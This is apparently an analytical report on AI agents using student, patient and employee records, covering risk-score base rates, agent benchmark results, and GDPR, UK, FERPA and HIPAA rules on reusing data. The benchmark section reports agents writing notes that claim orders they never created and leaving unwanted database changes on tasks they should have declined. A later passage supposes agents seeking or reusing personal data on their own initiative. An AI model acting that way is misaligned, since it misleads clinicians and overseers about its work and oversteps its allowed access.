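Workday also has a recruiting agent that finds and grades candidates and schedules interviews, "leaving the hiring decision to recruiters". The recruiter makes the formal decision, but the agent's grades can determine who is considered. If 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter only has time to read the 20 applications with the best grades, the other 380 people lose their chance because of their grades, without anyone deciding against them.

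A recruiter working alone would also skip many applications, perhaps by reading only the first 50 received, and a good grading system could easily be fairer than that. But the employer would have to show that the grades predict good work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that saving labour is an economic benefit and does not prove that the selection is lawful or predicts performance.

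Rankings of students raise the same issue. Suppose 5% of the 40,000 students at Ines's university will leave this year, and a risk score flags 80% of those who will leave and wrongly flags 10% of those who will stay.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 3,800 | 5,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 34,200 | 34,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

Only about 30% of the flags are correct. The score sounds better than that because it catches four-fifths of the students who will leave. But it also flags a tenth of the students who will stay, and there are 19 times as many of them, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

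Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the university does next. A flagged student is about six times as likely to leave as the average student, so the score is useful for deciding whom to help first. There are about 2.4 wrong flags for every correct one, so acting on every flag does more good than harm if the average benefit to a student who would have left is more than 2.4 times the average harm to one who would have stayed.

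An offer of help can pass this test easily. An unnecessary email takes perhaps a minute of a student's time, while a useful one might keep someone in education. The offers need to work only occasionally, but Arizona's retention figures matter because they help show whether the offers work at all. The flag can also do less visible harm, such as leading an adviser to expect less of a student after seeing the word "risk", but this harm is probably small if the flag leads only to an offer.

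A sanction, such as withholding grants from flagged students to avoid wasting money, fails the test. The 3,800 flagged students who would have stayed could lose their funding, and some might then leave because of it. Losing a grant wouldn't help the 1,600 correctly flagged students either, so there would be no benefit to offset that harm.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong flags but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose it catches only 30% of the students who will leave and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The university would then have 600 correct flags and 380 wrong ones, so about 61% would be correct. That is a great improvement if the university uses the flags to decide whom to telephone, but 380 students who would have stayed could still lose their grants.

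Even when the university only offers help, the ranking can determine who gets it. With 1,200 students per coach, as in Arizona, the university would have about 33 coaches with some 160 flagged students each. If a coach has time to write to 50 of them before the deadline for dropping a course, the student ranked 51st hears nothing. Ines could rank 51st because the software credited her with another student's tutoring visits, making her look better supported than she was, and no record would show that anyone had decided not to help her.

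### How well agents handle institutional records

Researchers have begun to test agents on this kind of work, and the agents have done much better on short tasks than on long ones. MedAgentBench, an early test in a simulated patient-record system, consists mostly of single steps such as finding a laboratory value or placing an order. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, completed 91% of the tasks in a later version of the test, and 98% with a memory component, according to *Medmarks* (2026).

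*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real consultations between family doctors and specialists, using modified records of Stanford patients. The agent has to search the chart, make a clinical judgement, create any orders or referrals and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The graders check whether the right orders exist in the system afterwards, as well as what the agent wrote.

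Two other tests cover the paperwork that Penny handles. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 135 tasks, such as requesting an authorisation or appealing a refusal, using imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 cases in the roles of hospital staff, insurers' reviewers and nurses coordinating care. The agents had to follow a handbook of 1,290 documents and could not take back a step once they had passed a case on.

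*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,150 office tasks in simulated company databases, including human resources tasks. *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an independent rerun with newer models. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 75 tasks with real patient data, such as correcting X-ray reports and searching large clinical databases.

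| Test | Work tested | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysicianBench* | Clinical tasks with orders | GPT-5.5 | 46% |
| *HealthAdminBench* | Authorisations, appeals and equipment orders | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% |
| *χ-Bench* | Authorisations, insurer reviews and care coordination | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% |
| *EnterpriseOps-Gym* | Human resources tasks only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% |
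| *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* | All eight kinds of office task | Claude Fable 5 | 51% |
| *HealthAgentBench* | Analysis of patient data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% |

These scores are low partly because an agent fails the whole task if it misses one requirement. In the rerun by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. In *HealthAdminBench*, GPT-5.4 got about 83% of the steps right but finished about 27% of the tasks.

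Strict grading is right for an agent that works alone, because an insurer can reject an appeal over one missing document. It is too harsh for an agent that prepares drafts, because a draft that lacks one document still saves the clerk most of the work. The same agent could therefore be useful for drafting, as Penny is used today, but unsafe if it submits appeals independently, as Epic intends Penny to do later. Appeals were among the harder tasks for general-purpose agents in tests by Bedi and colleagues, and the best agent completed 25% of them.

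Penny might do considerably better than that, because Epic built it for this work. Bedi and colleagues trained a small open model on 100 of their tasks. It then completed 40% of the 35 tasks they had held back, 23 percentage points more than before training and over 14 points more than the best general model they compared it with.

The types of error matter as much as their number. In *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.5 seldom reached a wrong conclusion. It more often left something out, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes wrote the right action in the note without creating the order, so a doctor reading the note could reasonably believe that the patient's scan was booked. In another case, Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug that was listed in the chart.

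Agents also gave inconsistent results. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of the *PhysicianBench* tasks, so a successful trial run is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. When Chen and colleagues had an agent work through all their cases in one session, instead of starting a new session for each case, it completed 3.8% of them.

Malay and colleagues included 30 tasks that an agent should decline because they were impossible or against policy, such as ones involving an inactive employee. The best model declined cleanly about 54% of the time. Otherwise, it tried to do the task or left unwanted changes in the database. Expert-written plans helped with ordinary tasks, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate in human resources from 22% to 57%. An employer that wants reliable personnel changes may therefore do better to specify the steps in advance, though this gives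 up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

Models have improved unevenly since the earliest of these tests. Claude Opus 4.5 led the original *EnterpriseOps-Gym* with 37% across all tasks in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 51% in the July rerun, which used somewhat different software. Human resources was the hardest area in the rerun, at 26%. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, the live leaderboard, still ranked Fable 5 first in early December, after GPT-6.2 Astra was added.

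*HealthAgentBench* tested the most recent models in the table. GPT-6 Astra completed 51% of the tasks, behind Opus 5.5. Most of these tasks involve analysing records, not changing them. In one group, the researchers planted errors in hospital data, including impossible vital signs and conflicting personal details, and asked the agents to find them all. These tasks were among the difficult ones for the agents. An agent that acts on Harold's chart may therefore miss errors in it, even when it is looking for them.

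## Purpose limitation in European and British law

An agent can read Ines's records accurately and still use them for a purpose she was never told about. European and British law addresses this through purpose limitation, which is part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Most of the duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor*, such as a software supplier, handles the data on the controller's instructions. For student records, the controller is normally the university, even when an outside company runs the system.

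### What the rule requires

Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. *Processing* means almost anything an organisation does with data, including copying and storing them. A university may use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the controller applies suitable safeguards.

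The controller also needs one of the six *legal bases* in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of somebody's life, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. A public university usually relies on its public task when it teaches. That allows it to collect logins but doesn't settle what it may do with them afterwards. Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible new use needs a fresh legal basis. Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, suggests that the original one is enough, but recitals are not binding, so a careful controller checks that it has a basis for the new use too.

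*Data minimisation*, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It therefore depends on purpose limitation, because nobody can judge whether an agent needs Ines's Wi-Fi logs without knowing what the agent is for.

Article 9 gives some data stronger protection. It prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The prohibition can also cover ordinary data from which someone could infer these facts. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online (C-184/20), the EU Court of Justice held that the name of a spouse or partner was sensitive data because readers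 could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. On that reasoning, lunch swipes could become sensitive data once a university uses them to infer that a student is fasting.

### Two uses of the same logins

The GDPR would not normally cover Ines at her American university, so suppose she spends her third year at a public university in Ireland. The learning platform records each login to show her the right courses and keep her account secure. The university's privacy notice gives the purpose as delivering teaching. In November, Ines does not log in for two weeks. The university wants to act on the gap by offering her tutoring and, if it lasts a month, starting the procedure for withdrawing her from the course.

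The notice mentions neither use. Unless the university has Ines's consent or can rely on a suitable law, Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least five factors before going ahead.

The *link between the purposes* is close for tutoring, since a university that teaches a course also helps students who fall behind in it. The link is weaker for withdrawal, which ends the teaching. The university could argue that checking who is still taking part is normal in running a course, so there is some link, but mainly to enrolment and fees.

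The *context* includes the relationship between Ines and the university. She cannot take the course without logging in, so she had no choice about providing the data. She would probably expect a lecturer to notice her absence and ask whether she needed help. She has much less reason to expect logging in to also count as proof of attendance, unless the course rules say so.

On the *nature of the data*, both cases use the same logins, which are not obviously sensitive. A pattern of gaps can be sensitive, for instance if a student stops logging in for three days after each round of medical treatment. An offer of tutoring needs only the date of the last login, but a withdrawal procedure leads the university to ask why Ines was away, and her answer may include health data, which is subject to the stricter rules of Article 9.

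The *consequences* differ most. An unnecessary offer of tutoring takes a minute of Ines's time, but after a mistaken withdrawal she could lose a term, her grant and perhaps her permission to stay in the country.

The last factor is *safeguards*. For tutoring, the university could show the course tutor only the names of students with long gaps, and delete the list at the end of term. For withdrawal, an employee could look for other signs of study, such as submitted essays, and write to Ines before changing anything. Those steps would make a mistake less likely and easier to correct, but they would not make the two purposes more closely related or the use less surprising.

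Using login records for tutoring is probably compatible with the original purpose of delivering teaching, but using them to withdraw students probably is not. The GDPR does not weight the compatibility factors, so a regulator or court could disagree, especially if the university had always treated logins as attendance. The university, which has an interest in the outcome, makes the first judgement.

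The university could also avoid the test by telling students at enrolment that it uses logins to confirm that they are taking part. Withdrawal would then be one of the original purposes. The university would still need a legal basis, and the logins would have to be adequate for that purpose and not excessive. They may not be adequate, because a student who downloads all the readings in September and works offline looks the same as one who has given up.

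Consent is less promising, because a student who depends on the university for her degree may not feel free to refuse. A necessary and proportionate law requiring universities to check attendance could also authorise the use.

Many universities would describe both uses as "improving student outcomes". That phrase doesn't specify what the university will do, to whom or with which data. It could even cover withdrawing struggling students before the exam, since this raises the pass rate. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. A more useful statement would be "to find students who have not opened a course for two weeks, so that the course tutor can offer help", which makes it clear that withdrawal is a different purpose.

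### Two rulings on further use

The Court of Justice applied the compatibility test to routine IT work in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database and told Digi, and the Hungarian data protection authority later fined the company 100 million forints.

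The Court held that copying the data into a new database was further processing, even though the data never left the company. It required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new one. Digi had collected the data to carry out its customers' contracts, and errors in its systems could have interrupted their service, so the two purposes were linked. Customers could also reasonably expect a company to test its systems. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges, but it ruled that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and repairs required.

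*Digi* gives some support to institutions that pool records, because the court accepted that a new copy can serve a purpose compatible with the original one. But the ruling counts against a university that copies everything into a data lake and decides later what to do with it, because the university would have no new purpose to compare with the old one and no way of telling when it should delete the copy.

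*Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023) concerned a building project in Sweden. Tax law required the builder to keep an electronic register of when workers were on site. When the builder sued its client for payment, the client asked the court to order the release of the register to check the hours. The Court of Justice ruled that even a judge's order to release such data must satisfy Article 6(4). The order needs a basis in national law and must be necessary and proportionate. The judge must also consider the workers' interests and whether a less revealing version, such as one without names, would be enough.

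An employer who wanted to use Colin's time-clock records in a similar dispute therefore could not justify doing so merely because it already had them. The ruling also shows that purpose limitation is not absolute. The client in the Swedish case might have been paying for hours that nobody worked, and the register may have been the best evidence of that.

### What agents strain

In the login example, the university knew how it planned to use the data, so it could assess each use in advance. This is harder with an agent that chooses its own steps. The query that finds students who have not logged in for two weeks is the same for tutoring and for withdrawal, and only the agent's next action shows which purpose it served. An agent with the goal of "reducing inactive enrolments" might reasonably offer those students tutoring or withdraw them.

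Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addresses this in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). It treats an agent as a means and says that using one "is not a purpose in itself". A university therefore cannot give "running our student success agent" as its purpose for reading students' login records.

The AEPD suggests first considering how a person would do the same task. In its example, an agent finds a business trip in an employee's calendar and books it. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same work, which would raise the same questions about purpose, legal basis and necessary data. If the agent does nothing more with the data than the assistant would, the organisation needs no new legal basis.

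Comparing an agent with a human assistant is a good first check. If an assistant should not open Ines's medical chart to arrange tutoring, neither should an agent. But the comparison can hide a difference in scale. An assistant might look up one student who seems to be in difficulty, while an agent could examine 40,000 students every night, which is closer to surveillance even if each search is identical. The AEPD accepts that the comparison is only a start and that the organisation must then examine what the agent adds.

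One of those additions is memory, a store of past cases that developers often give agents so that they can handle later ones better. Suppose Ines tells a tutoring agent that she missed two weeks because of depression, and the agent saves this so that nobody asks her again. If the agent later works on withdrawals and searches that store, it will find the remark, even though nobody decided to use her health data for that purpose.

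The AEPD distinguishes between memory that covers the whole organisation, one type of processing, one case and one user. An organisation can put all of it in a single store and let the agent pick out what seems relevant, keep a separate memory for every purpose, case and user, or choose something in between. The AEPD leaves the design to the controller but regards separation between types of processing as the minimum. For example, a password that someone supplied for one purpose should not be available when the agent needs a password for another.

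The AEPD also asks whether the memory needs to contain personal data. A customer service agent may answer better if it remembers how earlier complaints ended, but it can often learn this without the customers' names. If it keeps the names, the organisation needs a justification for using one customer's data to deal with another's complaint. The AEPD suggests turning off lasting memory for riskier steps.

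The same problem arises in the logs of an agent that serves several purposes. If tutoring, housing and payroll all use one language model, its log can combine prompts and conclusions from all three, even if the departments keep separate databases. The AEPD proposes that the shared model record little more than the source and type of each request. Each department then keeps the contents of its own requests in a separate log, because without them nobody could check what the agent did.

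Logs also contain data about the staff who use the agent. The AEPD warns that these logs can become detailed profiles of employees' behaviour. If a university keeps advisers' prompts for security and a manager later reads them to judge who is working hard, that is a further use of the advisers' data.

For data minimisation, the AEPD asks organisations to list the data sources an agent may use for each type of processing, and to divide the task into steps. To check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. An agent doesn't need the recipient's name to correct the spelling in an email. It needs the name to send the email, but has no reason to analyse the text at that step. For the tutoring offer, the platform could return only a list of students with long gaps, not the full logs.

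The AEPD also sees ways agents could protect people. An agent might use sensitive data that a task requires without showing the data to any employee, or remove details that could bias the person who makes the final decision. Organisations could place a small language model between steps to catch personal data that the next step does not need. These are advantages over a clerk who has to read the whole file to find one date, but they depend on the organisation building the agent that way.

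If an agent leads an organisation to use data for a new purpose, the organisation must tell people before the new use begins, even if that use is compatible with the original purpose. A university's agent that comes up with a new use halfway through a task would therefore have to stop until the university had told people.

### The British regulator's position

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar view in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agentic AI. Organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, even when they cannot fully control or predict it. They still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept.

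The ICO is concerned that organisations will write purposes broad enough to cover anything an unpredictable agent might do. It wants them to set a specific purpose for each stage, including development and use, and to use data only in ways people can reasonably expect. This would rule out a purpose such as "improving student outcomes".

The ICO also says that organisations should not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must be able to justify its access to each source. It compares this to the *principle of least privilege* in computer security, under which users and programs get only the permissions they need. An organisation could also make an agent ask a person before it opens personal data, or mask some of the details.

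Some of the people the ICO consulted preferred to give agents more data from the start, because context helps them do better and more personal work. Others said that too little data would severely limit what agents can do. Ines's case supports this concern. The agent left her alone because network logs showed her phone on the library Wi-Fi, and a university normally collects those logs to run the network. Under a strict reading of purpose limitation, the agent could not have used them to avoid a needless visit. The law accepts some such mistakes to stop a university from searching all its records whenever a student goes quiet.

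Others proposed widening an agent's access in stages as it proves reliable. This is sensible for managing errors, but it doesn't address purpose. A year of handling logins flawlessly shows that an agent is reliable, but has no bearing on whether Ines's medical chart is relevant to tutoring.

The ICO goes further than the AEPD on inferred data. An agent might deduce something about a person's health or religion and use it in a decision, even though the organisation never meant to process such data. The ICO expects organisations to assess beforehand whether this could happen. If it could, they must either use technical measures to prevent the inference, or have a legal basis and an Article 9 exception and tell people about it. Explicit consent will seldom work unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that does not use the sensitive data.

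It is uncertain how well such measures would work. The ICO acknowledges that it is unclear which technical methods could let agents achieve their goals while handling data properly. It also expects that more capable agents might look for new personal data without people's knowledge, or reuse data from another context on their own initiative. Its guidance is clearer about what organisations are responsible for than about how they can meet those responsibilities.

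### Can the rule survive agents?

National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues that agents make purpose limitation meaningless. The GDPR assumes that a controller can say, when it collects data, what it will do with the data. Because an agent chooses its own steps, any earlier statement of purpose risks being a "legal fiction".

The paper gives the example of an agent that reads a fitness tracker. The agent begins by counting steps and later infers that the wearer is burnt out or has a heart condition, an inference that neither the wearer nor the developer foresaw. This may be the further processing that the GDPR was meant to prevent, but according to the paper, the agent cannot pause mid-task to carry out an Article 6(4) assessment.

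Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, disagrees. According to the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, Beduschi regards the GDPR as the right baseline and agents as sophisticated tools, not controllers. The organisation that deploys an agent therefore stays responsible for it. Beduschi accepts that agents can shape how data is processed, by choosing methods and the order of tasks, and that this makes responsibility harder to trace. Someone's data is also difficult to erase once it has influenced how an agent makes later decisions.

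To add to the GDPR, Beduschi proposes that organisations document what their agents do, assess the effects on people's rights, audit the results and keep monitoring agents in use. As agents become more independent, Beduschi expects oversight to move from approving individual steps to supervising the whole system, with the ability to adjust or stop it.

Beduschi has the stronger argument about pausing. Article 6(4) makes the controller responsible for the assessment, which it can carry out before the agent starts. The university can decide that a tutoring agent may read login dates but not start withdrawals, even if it cannot foresee every query. An agent can also pause in practice, because the software that carries out its tool calls can refuse a call or hold it until a person reviews it. If a university cannot say what an agent will do with medical charts, the GDPR gives it a reason to withhold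 them from the agent.

The article recommends replacing static policies with controls that operate while the agent runs. Someone would still have to write down in advance which uses those controls should allow. That is a more precise form of purpose limitation, so it is hard to see how the controls could replace the principle.

The objection is much stronger for inferences because limits on access do not prevent them, as with Ines's lunch swipes. A university can list the data an agent may read, but not everything the agent might conclude from that data, so its assessment may miss some uses. Institutions would need some way to attach limits to what an agent infers as well as to what it reads.

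*National Law Review* also mentions the counterargument that a controller can satisfy the GDPR by declaring one broad objective at the outset. If regulators accepted that, the purpose limitation rule would remain in law but lose most of its effect. The ICO's warning about broad purposes suggests that it will not accept such a declaration, though a warning is weaker evidence than a fine or a court judgment against an organisation that relied on one.

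### Changes to the law

The UK has already changed its rules on further use. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the five factors into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, with little change, and added a list of uses that count as compatible without an assessment. These provisions took effect in February 2026. The list includes responding to emergencies, preventing or investigating crime, protecting someone's life, safeguarding vulnerable people, collecting tax and meeting a legal obligation. Ministers can add to it by regulation. The Act also makes clear that the controller still needs a legal basis for a compatible use.

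A British university that used card swipes to look for a missing student at two in the morning could probably rely on this list, if the search was necessary to protect the student. That would remove a doubt that might otherwise delay the search. Withdrawing a student for not logging in is not on the list, so the university would still have to go through the five factors. The Act is stricter about data collected with consent. An organisation can usually reuse such data only with new consent, or for a listed purpose if it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent.

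The rule has not changed in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, explains that it would treat further use for scientific research as automatically compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR already favours this reading, but the amendment would make clear that research needs no Article 6(4) assessment. In a draft from early 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, made the same clarification for archiving and statistics.

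Much would then depend on what counts as research. Another draft by the Council of the EU proposed a definition based on independence, public benefit, a systematic method and results that others can verify. A university that searched records for absent students every night would struggle to meet that definition, so it could not avoid the test just by calling the search research.

By June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contained changes to 14 articles of the GDPR. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, so that data might not count as personal even if somebody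 could use them to identify a person. This could have mattered a great deal for pooled records, because purpose limitation would not apply if a university replaced names with codes and the result no longer counted as personal data.

The Council would also let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* notes that the EU's data protection bodies had called this amendment unnecessary because existing guidance already covers the point. The amendment would affect institutions whose suppliers want to train models on student or patient data. The AEPD treats such training as a separate purpose from the service the institution is paying for.

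Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a December update from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks have paused because of a split in the EPP, its largest political group.

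The EU has already adopted a different approach for health data. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, lists permitted and prohibited *secondary uses*, meaning uses other than caring for the patient. Researchers, companies and public bodies will apply to a national authority for a permit. They will normally work with anonymised data, or with data that has codes in place of names if anonymised data would not be enough. Patients can opt out.

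| Secondary use of health data | Status |
|---|---|
| Public health monitoring, health policy and official statistics | Permitted for public bodies |
| Teaching in health and care subjects | Permitted |
| Health research, including training and testing AI | Permitted |
| Improving treatment by learning from other patients' data | Permitted |
| Decisions that harm people, based on their health data | Prohibited |
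| Decisions about job offers, or worse terms for insurance or credit | Prohibited |
| Advertising and marketing | Prohibited |
| Developing harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons | Prohibited |

A list is easier to apply than five unweighted factors. An authority cannot grant a permit for a purpose that is not on the list of permitted purposes, so an applicant gains nothing by describing its purpose vaguely. The prohibitions also stop an insurer from arguing that charging some patients higher premiums is compatible with the reasons their data was collected. However, a list cannot cover every good use in advance, and changing an EU regulation takes years.

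Most of the rules on secondary use will apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from 2031. They will not cover Harold's hospital in London because the UK is outside the EU. They also do not replace the GDPR for an EU hospital that already holds the records. Such a hospital would not need a permit to let an agent use its own patients' charts to chase unpaid bills, but it would have to justify the new purpose under the GDPR.

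## United States rules on student, patient and employee records

Federal law lets an adviser at Ines's American university read her login records to offer her tutoring, and lets the registrar read them to start withdrawing her, on much the same terms: each must need them for the job. The main US privacy laws each cover one kind of record, and their limits depend mostly on who holds it and who receives it. They have little like the European test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, so an institution can often lawfully reuse its own records.

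### Student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) dates from 1974 and applies to any school or university that receives money from the US Department of Education. It gives university students the right to see their records and challenge errors in them. It also bars universities from disclosing the records without written consent, unless an exception applies.

An *education record* is anything directly related to a student that the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), a case about pupils who marked each other's papers, the Supreme Court held that the marks were not education records before a teacher collected them. It suggested that "maintain" refers to records kept in a filing cabinet or "on a permanent secure database". A log that the network office deletes after 90 days might not fit that description, but the same log is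 harder to exclude once a data lake stores it indefinitely under a student's name.

For pooled records, the most important exception allows disclosure to *school officials* who have a *legitimate educational interest* in a record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, the Department of Education considers that officials have this interest if they need the record to fulfil their professional responsibilities. The university sets its own criteria for both terms and publishes them in an annual notice. The law firm Husch Blackwell points out in *Who Has a 'Legitimate Educational Interest' in Seeing Private Student Information?* (2015) that the regulations do not specify who the officials are, apart from teachers. A university can count advisers, registrars and human resources staff as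 officials.

*Family Educational Rights and Privacy*, a 2008 rule change in the Federal Register, also requires the university to use reasonable methods to keep officials out of records in which they have no such interest. FERPA requires the university to keep a list of who obtains a student's records, but the list does not appear to have to include school officials. Unless the university chooses to log their access, Ines may have no way of finding out that an adviser's agent has read her file 200 times.

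FERPA has no category for software, so a company that supplies an agent must itself qualify as a school official. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* sets four conditions. The company must do work that university employees would otherwise do, and the university must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records. The company must also use the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and meet the criteria for school officials in the university's annual notice.

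The outreach software at the University of Arizona could plausibly meet the first condition, since coaches used to gather the same information by hand. A contract, or sometimes a product's terms of service, can establish direct control. The company generally cannot sell the records or reuse them for another purpose, which should stop it from training a general product on identifiable student essays. It may disclose data, such as how long students take on a task, if it has properly removed their identities.

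People who receive education records usually cannot pass them on unless the student consents or another exception applies. For example, a city police officer who sits on a university's threat assessment team may not share what he reads there with his department. School officials may also use a record only for the purpose for which they received it. This is a form of purpose limitation, but the university chooses the purpose and can choose one as broad as "supporting student success".

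### How pooling changes a record's legal category

FERPA excludes some records from its definition of education records because one office keeps them to itself, and pooling those records can end the exclusion. Campus police records are outside FERPA if the police created them for law enforcement and still maintain them, so the police can release them without the student's consent. If an incident report is copied into a data lake run by the IT department, the police do not maintain the copy, so FERPA may protect it even though it does not protect the original. The Department of Education advises campus police to keep their records separate from education records.

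*Treatment records* are also excluded. A doctor, psychologist or similar professional makes and uses these records only to treat an adult or university student, and the university may disclose them only to people treating the student or to a doctor the student chooses. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services and U.S. Department of Education's *Joint Guidance on the Application of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act* (2019) explains that they become education records if the clinic discloses them to anyone else. The ordinary exceptions then apply, including the one for school officials. A university that puts counselling notes in a pool that advisers can query therefore turns them into education records, which have weaker protection. Billing records from the same clinic are education records from the start, because the clinic does not use them only for treatment.

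In 2016, the Department of Education advised universities in dispute with a student not to give their lawyers the student's medical records, including counselling records, without the student's consent or a court order, unless the case was about the treatment or payment for it. The advice isn't binding, but it makes it harder to argue that anyone with a work-related reason has a legitimate educational interest in a counselling note.

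More than 1,000 colleges take part in the National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement, run by Tufts University, which combines enrolment data with public voting records. In a February 2026 letter to university presidents, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) objected to mixing *directory information*, such as names and addresses, with other student data. Universities may release directory information unless a student opts out, but according to the letter, they cannot disclose the combined records without consent.

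Tufts maintained in its *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026) that the study's design complies with FERPA. The Department called its analysis preliminary. The Department objected to disclosure outside the institution, so a university that matched the same data for its own advisers could still rely on the school-official exception.

FERPA has no separate rules for AI. In July 2025, the Department of Education told schools that AI tools must comply with FERPA, but it did not change what FERPA requires. Langevine (2026), in *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, asks the Department for binding limits on using student data for AI beyond core educational functions. Such limits would matter most for work inside the university, where FERPA currently leaves the most discretion.

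### Patient records

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. They may use and disclose a patient's information without the patient's permission for *treatment*, *payment* and *health care operations*. Operations is the broadest purpose and includes quality reviews, staff training, business planning and general administration.

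Epic's agents fit within these purposes. Art's chart summaries count as treatment, and Penny's insurance appeals count as payment. An agent that studies why appointments run late would count as operations. A hospital can often connect an agent to its charts without asking patients for permission, though an outside supplier must sign a contract that limits what it does with the data. The hospital needs a patient's written authorisation to use their chart for most marketing, or to give it to their employer for a decision about a job.

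HIPAA's *minimum-necessary standard*, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, also requires "reasonable efforts" to limit information to the minimum needed for the purpose. Ohio State University tells its staff that, where the standard applies, a hospital cannot use or send a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. If Penny appeals to an insurer over a knee operation, it should send the notes about the knee and leave out the patient's psychiatric history.

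The standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives information for treatment. A surgeon can ask another hospital for the full chart, including through the networks that connect hospitals' record systems, and the other hospital does not have to decide which pages are relevant. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises the US health department on health data, recommended leaving this exemption unchanged.

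HHS's published answer *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* applies the exemption to disclosures between providers. Uses within one hospital remain subject to the minimum necessary standard, even for treatment. The hospital has to decide which staff need which kinds of information, although HHS gives it wide discretion. An agent that helps doctors is therefore not automatically entitled to every chart in the hospital.

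HHS has changed the privacy rule to encourage more sharing. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reports that the new version appeared on 19 November 2026 and takes effect on 19 January 2027. HHS argued that parts of the old rule might discourage coordination of care. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) says that organisations have until July 2027 to comply and will have to answer patients' requests for their own records within 15 days instead of 30. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the changes cover sharing with social services.

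According to NCVHS (2026), the original 2021 proposal included an exemption from the minimum-necessary standard for disclosures to insurers that coordinate an individual's care. Such an exemption would let an insurer's care-management agent receive a full chart on the same terms as a surgeon, even though the insurer also decides what to pay for.

A separate update to HIPAA's security rule, proposed in January 2025, would require organisations to include AI software that handles patient data in their security risk assessments. HHS has postponed the final version until July 2027, according to a July 2026 advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

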